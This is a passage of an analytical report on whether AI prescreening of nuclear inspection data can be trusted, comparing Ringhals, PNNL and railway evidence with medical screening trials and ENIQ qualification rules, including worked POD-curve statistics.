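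Vattenfall wanted the model to screen all the data before any analyst saw it, which an EPRI manager described to EPRI Journal as "kind of an aggressive first step". Ringhals had no mock-ups, so EPRI shipped some from the United States. The model had to flag every known flaw in a blind test before the examiners could start their part. It did, and every examiner then passed.

This is better evidence than the mock qualification because a separate body judged it and the flaws were hidden. But EPRI Journal doesn't report how many flaws or examiners there were, or how often the same examiners passed without AI, so we can't conclude that the flags helped them. The examiners could also search the whole dataset during the test, not just the flagged areas, although the model had already flagged every flaw.

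In the first outage, the analysts didn't trust the model and read all the data themselves. Within several days they were confident that it wasn't missing anything. In the second outage, Vattenfall relied on the model's flags from the start. According to an EPRI presentation, a technician with the highest certification grade reviewed the flagged areas in the June outage instead of all the data.

The analysts were sensible to read every record at first, but an unflagged record tests the model's sensitivity only if it contains a defect. If the head had no cracks, they would have seen no misses even from a useless model. If they had confirmed five cracks and the model had flagged all five, that would show with 95% confidence only that the model detects at least about 55% of cracks. EPRI Journal doesn't report how many cracks there were.

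The analysts could also have missed a crack that the model missed, particularly if they had already seen the flags when they read the rest. Measuring a low miss rate takes far more than a few uneventful days, even though those days are enough to make people comfortable with the software. The evidence for leaving data unread at Ringhals comes mostly from the blind test with mock-ups. The first outage mainly added evidence that the model worked smoothly with the plant's data. The inspection also took less time, but EPRI Journal gives no figure.

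By August 2026, the model had qualified for use at Ringhals 3 and 4 and was supporting oversight of inspections at three US plants, according to EPRI Journal. The US plants may provide more evidence about misses, because the utility uses the AI to check a contractor's work and the official analysts still read all the data. EPRI says this backup role needs no qualification. If the utilities published every crack that only the analysts or only the model found, they would provide the comparison that the Ringhals inspections can't, at almost no extra cost.

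### An independent test on welds

With NRC sponsorship, PNNL tested a different Trueflaw model, built to find flaws in dissimilar metal welds, which join parts made of different metals, such as a pipe and a reactor nozzle. PNNL used its own mock-ups, mostly pieces of pipe about a foot across, with thermal fatigue cracks and a few machined notches.

The researchers scanned each weld from both sides and gave the data to a version of the model they had received in April 2025. A highly qualified ultrasonic inspector compared each of the model's marks with the known flaws. The model detected 92.5% of the flaws (95% bounds of 81% and 99%) and missed three.

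PNNL doesn't state the number of flaws in its slides, but three misses at a 92.5% detection rate imply about 40. The other published measures imply about 47 false calls, so just over half of the scored marks were false. PNNL lists the high false call rate as a limitation, but it may be tolerable for triage, since only one in 158 flags in the example inspection is a real defect. The mock-ups contain so many flaws that the share of false marks is a poor guide to what would happen in a plant. An operator needs the number of false calls per metre of sound weld.

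The scoring also leaves out some of the reviewer's work. In one example, the model made six marks on data with two flaws. PNNL counted one mark on each flaw as a detection and rejected the other four, because three were repeat marks on the first flaw and one had no size. A reviewer would still have to look at all six, or at least recognise that several are on the same flaw.

With prescreening, no analyst would have seen the three flaws that the AI missed. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how large those flaws were and on how many of the same 40 flaws human analysts would miss. PNNL's slides include neither figure, so the AI's 92.5% detection rate could be better or worse than the analysts' rate.

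The conditions also favoured the model. PNNL collected the data with the same procedure the developers had used for the training data, and excluded scans of cast stainless steel because no suitable procedure existed. This is fair, since operators shouldn't use a model outside its stated scope, but performance can collapse on unfamiliar data. PNNL's own research network flagged none of 128 crack images from a pipe unlike the plate it was trained on.

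Elen's *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* confirms that a newer version of Trueflaw's model then detected all the flaws but also made more false calls. Simply lowering the detection threshold would have the same effect. To tell whether the model improved or just flags more indications, PNNL would need to compare the two versions' detection rates at the same number of false calls.

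Detecting 40 out of 40 flaws demonstrates a detection rate of at least about 93%, so the two versions may detect new flaws at similar rates. Both versions were also tested on the same mock-ups, so if the developers learned which flaws the first version had missed, they could have fixed those cases without improving the model on others. Testing both versions on a new set of hidden flaws would show whether the improvement extends beyond those cases.

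Trueflaw's results also show why outside tests matter. Its slides, published by Teknologiateollisuus, report that its weld model passed on qualification data in 2022. Three years later, a newer version missed three flaws on PNNL's mock-ups. Those flaws and welds may have been harder, and both results can be true. But an operator who had seen only the 2022 result would have expected too much.

PNNL doesn't appear to have published a final report yet. An NRC (2026) agenda listed the evaluation for a January meeting with the industry, and PNNL (2026) still described it as under way in June. Elen lists the reactor head model among those the laboratory had not yet evaluated. So although the model that analysts relied on at Ringhals has been qualified, apparently no independent measurement of its sensitivity has been published.

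### Steam generators and axles

The most detailed public evaluation of automated eddy current software is a test that Argonne National Laboratory ran for the NRC. The NRC published it in 2016, four years after Argonne finished the manuscript. The test used a mock-up steam generator with hundreds of flaws. Experts from industry, Argonne and the NRC had checked that the flaws' signals looked like those found in real plants.

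The engineers chose the program's settings using 13 tubes and tested them on another 12. They then adjusted the settings based on the results and ran the same 12 again. This helps show how settings affect performance, but the second run gives a poor estimate of performance on new tubes because the settings had been adjusted using results from those same 12.

The program's results could vary widely with its settings. For one signal near the edge of a tube support plate, different rules produced five entries, with amplitudes from 0.54 to 1.95 volts. With a threshold of 1 volt, some of those rules would have reported the signal and others would not have. For another signal, at a dented support, one rule placed the flaw on the inside of the tube and another on the outside. The program also reported magnetic markers near the tube ends as possible flaws.

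Argonne compared the program's detection rates with those of human teams on the same mock-up. The program's rates depend on one older rule-based product and the settings chosen for it, so they are weak evidence of how well a trained model would perform. The NRC's general warning, which applies to both kinds of software, is that replacing human inspectors may make it harder for a plant to detect new kinds of damage or other problems, such as supports that move during operation. Argonne couldn't measure that risk because its mock-up contained the kinds of flaw commonly seen in the field.

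Railway axle inspection provides the longest record of people viewing only what a modern model flags. According to Trueflaw's slides in Teknologiateollisuus, the inspection company Dekra has used AI since 2019 on ultrasonic data from hollow axles. The model lists possible flaws in a report, and the inspector looks only at those places. The data are noisy, especially those from old axles.

Seven years of use show that inspectors find the arrangement practical, but the slides give no miss rate. Readers couldn't infer one from a lack of known failures. Suppose Dekra had inspected 50,000 axles, five had cracks, and the model missed two of those. Its sensitivity would be only 60%, yet both axles might stay intact until a later inspection found the cracks or the railway retired the axles.

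Old scans could make this case much more useful. After seven years, some of the axles have presumably been inspected several times, so Dekra may already have the scans it needs to check whether newly found cracks were visible earlier and make a first estimate of how many were missed in service.

### Time saved, detection in mock-ups and misses in service

An operator who reads that AI triage "works" should check which column of the following table the evidence belongs in, because a good result in one column doesn't make up for missing evidence in another.

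| Evidence | Reading or time saved | Detection of known flaws in mock-ups | Misses in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor head model on previously missed cracks (developer's test) | 87% of the data unflagged | Not part of this test | None among cracks that people later found; number of cracks not given |
| 2022 field trial (developer's test) | 98% of the data unflagged; about 4 minutes per penetration | Not part of this test | None found by comparison with the official analysis, which could have missed the same cracks |
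| Mock qualification (developer's test) | 41 to 87% of the data unflagged | All flaws flagged; number not given | Not tested |
| Ringhals, 2025 (judged by a qualification body) | Shorter examination; no figure given | All flaws flagged in a blind test | None noticed while analysts read everything; no rate measured |
| Weld model, 2025 (independent test) | Not measured | 92.5%, then 100% with more false calls | Not tested |
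| Eddy current software, published 2016 (independent test) | Not measured | Varied with the program's settings | Not tested |
| Railway axles since 2019 (developer's account) | Inspectors view only flagged places; no figure given | No figure given | No rate given |

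## What does medical screening show about relying on AI triage?

Industrial studies provide little evidence about defects missed in real inspections, because a crack that everyone overlooks usually stays hidden. Breast screening partly solves this problem. If radiologists miss a cancer, the woman may notice a lump before her next screening, and a cancer registry then links the diagnosis to her earlier images. Doctors call a cancer diagnosed between screenings an interval cancer. Screening programmes are also large enough for researchers to randomly assign people to AI-supported or ordinary reading and observe enough cancers to compare the two.

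Not every interval cancer was overlooked at screening, though. According to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, the cancer may have grown since the scan, a radiologist may have overlooked it, or mammography may have been unable to show it. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the images from 119 interval cancers in Switzerland and saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%). If that share is typical, even a perfect reader would catch fewer than a third of interval cancers at the earlier screening.

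### Smears that a machine could file unread

A cervical smear is a sample of cells on a glass slide, which a laboratory worker searches under a microscope for abnormal cells. In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved AutoPap, a machine that could file some slides without anyone reading them (a later version is called FocalPoint). Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* describes a study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, in which AutoPap produced fewer misses and false calls than standard practice at the time.

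The approval came with conditions, which beudamed, a database of medical devices, reproduces:

- AutoPap files up to 25% of the slides it successfully processes.
- It selects at least 15% of them for a second manual review.
- Laboratories may use it only on conventionally prepared slides, and not on slides they have designated as high risk.
- Users must be trained laboratory staff working under a qualified supervisor.

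AutoPap could remove at most 250 of every 1,000 processed slides from human reading, but it added at least 150 second readings of other slides. A laboratory that had previously read each slide once would therefore save at most 100 readings per 1,000 slides.

Screening machines also fail to process some specimens. *Primary screening for cervical cancer precursors* reports that, of 9,665 specimens put through AutoPap in 2000 and 2001, the machine could not process 977 (10.1%), and 12 of those were abnormal. If a laboratory had treated every slide without a warning as normal, nobody would have examined those 12.

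The FDA says that qualified cytologists and pathologists should interpret the images from a newer product, the Genius Cervical AI system, and should go back to the glass slide if they are uncertain.

### MAVARIC, a trial of prescreening within a slide

Other systems for reading smears choose which parts of a slide people look at. *Cost‐Effectiveness of Computer‐Assisted Cytology in a Primary hrHPV‐Based Cervical Cancer Screening Programme* describes a standard protocol in which software selects 22 small areas for a technician to check. The technician can stop there if they all look normal, but if any looks abnormal, someone examines the slide manually. This is very similar to prescreening inspection data from a reactor head.

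*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) tested two systems of this kind in a randomised trial of more than 70,000 samples from women in Manchester. Every sample had a manual reading, so no woman depended on the software alone. About two thirds also had an automation-assisted reading, which let the researchers compare the two methods on the same slides. They judged the readings against precancerous changes confirmed in tissue.

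Automation-assisted reading was 8% less sensitive than manual reading, according to Medical News Today, mainly because it missed low-grade abnormalities. Kitchener acknowledged that it could save time but did not see enough reason to recommend it.

The main safety argument for prescreening is that people recognise more defects when they have less to look at. In MAVARIC, any such gain was too small to make up for what people didn't see, even with an advantage that the software would lack on a reactor head. An abnormal slide may contain many abnormal cells, and one revealing area is enough to trigger a manual examination, whereas a single crack may lie in a single region. The laboratory staff also found the automation-assisted work monotonous, so having less to look at doesn't necessarily keep people alert.

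But the software is old, and a modern model might select better areas. The 8% also applies to slides that people partly read. It is not the miss rate of FocalPoint's "No Further Review" category, which Kitchener and colleagues assessed separately.

Newer software has done better. *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, a study of 700,000 women in China, found that AI-assisted reading was more sensitive than manual reading. Cytologists agreed with more than 99% of the AI's normal results, which the researchers take as a sign that AI could exclude most normal slides. That conclusion needs more support, because most slides are normal anyway and cytologists may misread the same slides as the AI.

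### MASAI: one reader or two

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. The MASAI trial used AI to decide which examinations needed only one. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that the software scored each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth expected at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, so a person read every image. The 342 examinations that the software failed to analyse received standard care.

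Radiologists saw the score from the start, but the software hid its marks on the image until they had finished their own reading. The researchers deliberately used the prevalence effect, hoping that a low score would discourage false alarms and a high one would make radiologists more willing to report a cancer.

The first three rows of results below come from Hernström and colleagues. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) followed the women for interval cancers and reported the last two rows in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

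| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Using AI triage, radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives. This is the strongest evidence for any form of AI triage.

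The result for interval cancers is less precise. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as its test required, but even with more than 100,000 women it couldn't establish whether interval cancers went up or down.

The sensitivity figures count a cancer as missed only if it appeared as an interval cancer. The published rates imply 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, which brings the known cancers to 420 and 355. Random assignment should have given the two groups roughly equal numbers of cancers, so the control group probably contained several dozen that neither the radiologists nor the women had noticed. If it also had 420, standard double reading found 62% of them instead of 73.8%. Some of these cancers may grow so slowly that they never cause harm.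 Counting a defect as missed only when it causes a failure would likewise make inspection look more sensitive than it is, with or without AI, because slow-growing defects are left out.

MASAI tested single reading of low-scoring images together with the AI's scores and marks, so its results can't show that one reader is safe without that help. Removing the second reader could hardly have increased detection by itself, so the improvement must have come mostly from the scores and marks, and it may have hidden a small loss from single reading. Radiologists in the AI group also found fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 against 40), which can be hard to see. That difference could easily be chance, but a model can improve detection overall and still be weak on one type of defect.

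An operator could copy this arrangement in steam generator inspection, where two analysts already read all the data. One analyst would read the low-scoring tubes and two would read the rest. This would save at most half the reading, far less than prescreening is expected to save. It would save nothing on a reactor head that has only one full reading.

### PRAIM: labels and warnings

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes two separate uses of AI in the German PRAIM study. The software labelled the least suspicious examinations "normal". If a radiologist judged a highly suspicious examination to be harmless, the software's safety net displayed a warning and marked the suspicious area. Radiologists still read every examination, including those labelled normal.

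The analysis covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. They recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. But this wasn't a randomised trial. Radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, and some used it mainly for examinations already labelled "normal". The researchers corrected for this, and several checks supported the correction, though an unmeasured difference could remain. The research team included staff from Vara, the company that makes the software.

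The safety net warned radiologists 2,233 times after they had judged an examination normal. They changed their minds in 1,077 cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other warnings, and only follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

Radiologists in the AI group also found 20 cancers in examinations that the AI had labelled normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations labelled normal, the reading workload would have fallen by 56.7% and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI.

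Whether this supports leaving low-scoring images unread depends on the comparison. A programme that used the safety net and also read every image would find both the 204 cancers and the 20. The safety net is a reason to use AI, but it doesn't require anyone to stop reading the "normal" images. Leaving them unread saves time but misses those 20 cancers, about 1.2% of all the cancers found in the AI group. A health service may reasonably accept that, especially if radiologists are scarce.

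The calculation could understate the harm because it counts only cancers that radiologists found. In the control group, they found 25 among 107,164 examinations that the AI had labelled normal. At that rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group instead of 20. Perhaps seeing the label made them less likely to notice a cancer, which would be automation bias. They read these examinations quickly, with a median time of 16 seconds, compared with 30 for examinations without a label. But they recalled a slightly larger share of women with a "normal" label than radiologists in the control group did, so they weren't simply accepting the label. The numbers are also small, so chance or the radiologists' choice of viewer could explain much of the gap. Data on interval cancers would help show whether the label led radiologists to miss cancers, but Eisemann and colleagues did not have them yet.

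British researchers tested a more cautious form of the safety net idea in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings*. Two people read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI flagged her mammogram, senior readers reviewed the case. If the AI missed a cancer, the woman still had the same two readings she would have had without the AI.

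### AITIC: counting what an unread group would lose

The Spanish AITIC trial came closer to true prescreening. In its AI strategy, nobody would read low-risk mammograms, and two radiologists would read the others with AI support. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)* specifies human reading for scores above 7.

According to ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), all 31,301 examinations in the trial went through both standard double reading and the AI strategy. This is a good design for an industrial operator to copy because it shows what prescreening would have missed while a full reading still protects everyone.

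The AI strategy reduced reading by 63.6%. Allegretto (2026), in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women and recalls from 4.8% to 5.5%. Across the group, that means about 30 more cancers found and 220 more women called back for tests. Detection rose with ordinary two-dimensional mammograms but stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which builds a picture from several angles.

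ScreenPoint, which makes the software, says the AI strategy missed 11 cancers and standard reading missed 54. By those counts, the AI strategy would have found 43 more cancers, but the detection rates imply a difference of only about 30. The 11 may leave out some cancers that the strategy missed, such as those the AI flagged but radiologists dismissed.

For 10 of the 11 cancers, only one of the two radiologists in standard reading had reported the cancer, so people also found them difficult. That makes the loss look smaller, because a programme with a single reader would have missed some of them anyway. But it also suggests that the AI and people tend to miss the same cancers. Neither count includes cancers that both strategies missed, which would be found only as interval cancers, between screenings, or at a later screening.

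ScreenPoint also states that neither its US clearance nor its European certificate covers autonomous use. The trial suggests that a programme could leave most mammograms unread and still find more cancers than it does now, but it doesn't show what happens when a programme does this for years with no second reading to catch a change in the software or the images.

A model can also improve without getting better at finding the cancers that people miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a commercial model on Norwegian data. The older version gave the highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the figure stayed at about 45%. Most real flaws in an industrial test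 set are ones that people found, so a developer could report an improvement without noticing that the model was no better at finding the flaws that people miss.

### Chest X-rays and the seriousness of a miss

In autonomous reporting of chest X-rays, software issues a normal report and no radiologist reads the image. This is harder to evaluate than breast screening because a chest X-ray can show many conditions, including pneumonia, a collapsed lung, a tumour and an old fracture, and a single miss rate counts them all equally. Suppose radiologists would overlook ten healed fractures in a set of images, while the software would overlook four healed fractures and one early cancer. The software would have half as many misses, but most patients would prefer the radiologists. A study therefore has to compare the severity of the misses, as well as report how many images the software removes from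 radiologists' workload.

AI can also prioritise chest X-rays without leaving any unread. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, tested software that moves suspicious images up the queue for a person to read sooner, while the others wait longer. Prioritisation is attractive for inspection data too, if there is time to read the whole queue. If an outage ends while half the low-priority records are still unread, the plant has unintentionally switched to prescreening.

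### How far the results carry over

The conditions in breast screening differ from those in industrial inspection in ways that sometimes favour medicine and sometimes industry.

| | Breast screening | Industrial inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | About 1 in 80 to 1 in 160 examinations | 1 in 5,000 records in the example |
| Number of cases | More than 100,000 women in MASAI | 60 to 80 penetrations in one reactor head |
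| Time between examinations | 18 months to 2 years in Sweden | About 18 months at Palisades |
| Variety | One disease and standard views | Many kinds of damage, shapes and probes |
| Follow-up | Symptoms, cancer registries and the next screening | Leaks, later inspections and laboratory examination |
| Harm from one miss | Usually one woman | From nobody to many people |

The prevalence range for breast screening comes from *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI) in reading screening mammography* and depends partly on whether researchers included interval cancers. The chance that an unread case is abnormal doesn't transfer to industrial inspection, because cancer is much more common than defects are in the example. In PRAIM's control group, radiologists found one cancer in about every 4,300 examinations labeled "normal". That is close to the 1 in 5,000 chance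 of a defect in an industrial record that no model has screened, so an industrial model could match the medical figure without detecting any defects.

The share of cases that can safely stay unread doesn't transfer either. AutoPap could file at most 25% of slides, PRAIM's software labelled 57% of examinations normal, and AITIC's strategy excluded about 64%. The example inspection leaves 97% unread. A lower prevalence makes a higher share plausible, but the medical trials didn't test a share that high.

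Industry, however, can use a lower threshold. Mammography programmes have to limit recalls because a false alarm causes anxiety and perhaps a biopsy. If the operator in the example flagged 6% of the records instead of 3%, the only cost would be $15,000 to read another 3,000 records.

Industry can't match the precision of the medical trials because it has too few cases. MASAI's published rates imply about 775 known cancers across its two groups. To collect that many defects, an operator would need 39 inspections like the example, or more than 250 reactor heads with three cracked nozzles each. Even with that many cancers, the trial left wide uncertainty about interval cancers. If an operator reports that prescreening caused no increase in failures at one plant, that is almost no evidence that prescreening is safe.

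Women in Sweden return for cancer screening about as often as reactors have outages, but a repeat examination may be less likely to catch a missed crack than a missed cancer. A missed cancer may cause symptoms between screenings, and different radiologists may read the next images. A crack may show no signs for years, as at Palisades, and a model that isn't updated may miss it at every inspection.

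Breast screening is an easier setting for a model because the images look much alike, but moving a model between sites still causes problems. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography AI on 115,973 British mammograms. The AI's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. When the researchers then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the new data differed enough that they had to recalibrate the threshold. Operators should expect at least as much trouble when they use a model on a component with a different shape or with a different probe.

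That study also followed women for 39 months, which helps explain why its sensitivity figures are lower than MASAI's. More cancers appear with time, so the measured sensitivity of the same readings falls as follow-up lengthens. A model's 92.5% detection of known flaws in mock-ups isn't comparable with a radiologist's 43.7%, because the mock-up figure counts only flaws that the test designers included.

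Cancer registries give medicine a clear advantage in counting misses because they record cancers diagnosed after screening. Industry can use destructive examination, and it can also plant known flaws to test its inspections, which medicine cannot do with cancers in women.

A health service can judge AI triage mainly by its total results. If AI helps radiologists find 76 more cancers among 53,000 women, the programme has probably improved, even if it misses a few cancers that two radiologists would have caught. In a plant, however, finding several shallow cracks doesn't make up for missing one that could cause an accident. The operator therefore has to show that the model detects the most dangerous defects, not just that it performs better on average. The contrast isn't absolute, since a country that uses one model for every mammogram could miss the same unusual type of cancer in many women.

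The safety net result carries over best to inspection data, because it doesn't depend on how rare defects are or on what the AI misses. The same arrangement might have caught the crack that analysts overlooked at Shearon Harris. But it saves no reading time, and its success isn't evidence that operators who mainly want to shorten an outage can leave records unread.

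## What must be shown before AI may decide what people see?

Before relying on an important inspection, a nuclear plant usually has to qualify it by showing an independent body that the procedure, equipment and people can find the defects they must find. In Sweden this is a legal duty. Vattenfall's *PBM2 edition 6E*, the plant owners' specification, quotes a regulation requiring operators to inspect reactor vessels with systems qualified to detect, characterise and size defects reliably.

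### Trials and a technical justification

Part of the evidence comes from trials on test pieces with deliberate flaws. In an open trial, the examiners know where the flaws are and explain how the procedure leads to each result, while in a blind trial they don't know where the flaws are. ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) warns that realistic test pieces can usually reproduce only a small fraction of the flaws that might occur.

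A technical justification is meant to fill that gap. It is a written case, based on physics, computer models, laboratory work and field experience, that the procedure would also find flaws that weren't in the trial. For instance, if a procedure finds a shallow crack tilted at the worst possible angle, there may be good physical reasons to expect it to find a deeper crack at an easier angle.

*Qualification Process* (Hjern, 2022) sets out the Swedish Qualification Centre's general rules. A trial should normally include at least ten defects, and the procedure must detect every defect at or above the target size. Analysts then take a blind test. If the test has ten or more defects, they must detect at least 80% of them, and they may not miss any defect as deep as the largest acceptable crack. False calls may not exceed 20% of the number of defects.

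Ten defects can't separate good performance from mediocre performance very well:

| True detection rate | Chance of finding 10 of 10 | Chance of finding at least 8 of 10 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 70% | 3% | 38% |
| 80% | 11% | 68% |
| 90% | 35% | 93% |
| 99% | 90% | Over 99.9% |

By the zero-failure calculation, a perfect score on ten flaws demonstrates a detection rate of only about 74%. At that rate, a model would fail to flag about five of the 20 defects in the example inspection. Most of the assurance therefore has to come from the technical justification, which is the hardest part to write for a trained model.

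### What ENIQ asks of a trained model

A conventional procedure states its criteria, such as a signal amplitude or shape, and engineers can explain why a crack should meet them. A neural network's criteria are spread across very many weights. In its 2026 methodology, ENIQ still says a procedure is unsuitable for qualification if it doesn't describe its decision steps in full, because the result could depend too much on the expert applying it.

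ENIQ's Recommended Practice 13, its 2021 guidance on machine learning, treats a finished model like any other software package, so the developer doesn't have to justify every parameter. This is reasonable for repeatability, since a frozen model gives the same answer for the same data whoever runs it. But it doesn't explain why the model should detect a crack unlike those in the trial, so ENIQ expects the justification to rely more on experiments and less on physical reasoning.

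The developer has to describe the training data in enough detail for someone else to judge whether the data are sufficient. The data should cover the whole inspection target and include representative examples of flaws and sound metal. The developer has to disclose any simulated or artificially varied data. ENIQ also wants to know how much the model depends on the particular examples it was trained on. Training several models on different parts of the data and comparing their results is one way to assess this.

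The data for training, for monitoring the training and for the final qualification must be kept separate. Separating the files isn't enough if several of them show the same crack, because a model trained on nine scans of a crack has a much easier task with the tenth.

ENIQ recommends replacing the usual open and blind trials with a single blind one. An open trial suits a written procedure because an examiner can explain each step, but a model can't do that, and a developer who knows the test flaws could tune the model to them. The blind trial should include some flaws smaller than the target size. Missing them doesn't fail the model, but the results show how much margin it has.

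The trial also needs flaws that are difficult for this particular model. In conventional qualification, the worst case is a flaw that returns a poor signal for physical reasons, but for a model it may be a flaw that returns a clear signal of a kind that was rare in training. The qualification body can choose such flaws only if it knows what the training data contained, which is the best reason to insist on a detailed description of that data.

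Finally, the model must be frozen. ENIQ mentions that a second model can train on the new data while the still-frozen qualified model does the inspections. Nobody may use the second model's results in an inspection until that model has been qualified as a new version.

A rising false call rate will often, but not always, give early warning that the AI is seeing unfamiliar data. ENIQ suggests watching the rate because such data should produce extra false calls before anyone notices a miss. But the PNNL network that flagged nothing on an unfamiliar pipe would have produced no extra false calls.

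### What changed in 2026

The fifth edition of ENIQ's methodology, issued in April 2026, changed very little for machine learning. The only related change in its revision history is that an appendix now lists Recommended Practice 13.

The main text still favors open trials for the procedure and equipment, separate from the tests of personnel, so that a failure can be traced to its source. This conflicts with the single blind trial in Recommended Practice 13. A qualification body can get most of the benefits of both approaches by keeping the trial blind and scoring the model's flags before any analyst sees them. If the process then misses a flaw, the body can tell whether the model or the analyst missed it.

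### EPRI's sequence and the Swedish one

EPRI proposed an examination of this kind in 2022, for a procedure in which analysts would read only what the model flags. The qualification body receives the frozen model beforehand. The examination then has four steps:

1. The inspection team collects data from the test pieces in the usual way.
2. The model processes the data and lists the regions it flags.
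3. The qualification body checks whether the model has flagged every flawed region in the scope of the procedure. If it hasn't, the examination ends in failure.
4. The candidate analyst reads only the flagged regions and reports what is there. The body marks the report against the normal limits for misses and false calls.

The third step follows from the American rule that a procedure must detect every flaw in its qualification test. Taking the steps in this order also prevents a skilled candidate from masking a weakness in the model.

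However, the third step counts only misses, so a model that flagged all the data would pass it, and the fourth step would then be an ordinary examination. The first weld model that PNNL tested would have failed the third step for its three misses, while the later version, which made more false calls, would have passed. A qualification body should therefore also limit how often a model may flag sound metal. Otherwise, it may certify a model that produces far more flags than reviewers can read attentively.

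Allowing repeated attempts also weakens the test. A model that detects 80% of flaws has an 11% chance of finding ten out of ten. If a developer submits five such models whose misses are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 43%. The body should record failed attempts and use new flaws for each attempt.

The Swedish qualification for Ringhals also tested the model first. Unlike EPRI's proposal, according to EPRI Journal, it held an open qualification before the blind one and let analysts in the blind test look at the entire dataset.

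EPRI's version is closer to strict prescreening, so it better measures how analysts perform when they see only flagged regions. The Swedish version gives analysts context they may need to tell a crack from weld noise.

It is probably best to let analysts open any data they want, both in the examination and in service, and to log what they open. EPRI suggests a compromise in which analysts must read a certain distance on either side of each flag. Whatever the rule is, it should be the same in the examination and the inspection. If analysts pass the examination with full access and later receive only cropped images, nobody has tested the process the plant uses.

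### How to fit a POD curve

A pass shows that the model found the test flaws, but not how quickly its performance drops as flaws get smaller. A POD curve estimates this, and ENIQ lists such curves among the suitable measures for a trained model.

Suppose a qualification body gives a model 60 separate cracks, ten at each of six depths:

| Crack depth | 1 mm | 2 mm | 3 mm | 4 mm | 5 mm | 6 mm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
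| Flagged, of 10 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 10 |

These are hit-or-miss data, because the model either flags a crack or doesn't. A common way to turn them into a curve is logistic regression, which assumes that the logarithm of the odds of detection rises in a straight line with depth *a*:

ln[POD / (1 − POD)] = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × *a*.

Software finds the two constants that make the observed hits and misses most probable, here *b*₀ = −5.87 and *b*₁ = 1.68. The curve gives a POD of 50% at 3.5 mm and about 92% at 5 mm.

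The depth at which the curve reaches 90% is called a90. At 90%, the odds are 9 to 1 and their logarithm is 2.20, so

a90 = (2.20 + 5.87) / 1.68 = 4.8 mm.

Another 60 cracks would give a slightly different curve, so engineers also calculate a lower 95% confidence limit for the POD at each depth. The depth at which that limit reaches 90% is called a90/95. It is 5.8 mm in this example, using the standard large-sample approximation. An inspector can say with 95% confidence that the model flags at least 90% of cracks 5.8 mm deep, if they resemble the cracks in the test.

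If the inspection must find 90% of 5 mm cracks, the model is good enough by the best estimate, but the test hasn't demonstrated it. Testing with more cracks would narrow the gap between a90 and a90/95. With 240 cracks and the same hit rates, a90 would stay at 4.8 mm and a90/95 would fall to 5.2 mm.

Under prescreening, the detection rate must also account for the cracks analysts miss. If analysts recognise 95% of flagged cracks at every depth, the whole process detects 90% of cracks only at depths where the model flags about 94.7%. In the example, this raises a90 from 4.8 to 5.2 mm, before allowing for statistical uncertainty.

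The logistic curve also assumes that detection approaches 100% as cracks get deeper. Suppose a model misses 15% of cracks at every depth because they lie beside dents. Its POD will never exceed 85%, so it has no true a90, but the formula will still produce one as long as the fitted curve slopes upwards. A smooth curve through all the data can easily hide a pattern in the misses, so the tester should examine each miss among the largest flaws and check whether these misses share a location, a shape or a type of noise.

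### What a pass doesn't show about field data

ENIQ expects a model to perform the same in the real inspection as it did in qualification. The software won't get tired or nervous, but this still isn't safe to assume, because a plant's own deposits, repairs, worn probes and unusual welds can make its data differ from the data used in qualification.

Test flaws may also resemble the training flaws more closely than cracks that form in service do. EPRI trained its reactor head model partly on open mock-ups, and the blind test in Sweden used mock-ups made through an EPRI programme. If the same manufacturers used the same methods for both sets, the model could have done well partly because it had learned what manufactured flaws look like. EPRI doesn't say how closely the sets were related, and the model's success on real cracks at a US plant is evidence against this explanation. A qualification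 body should still ask who made the flaws and how.

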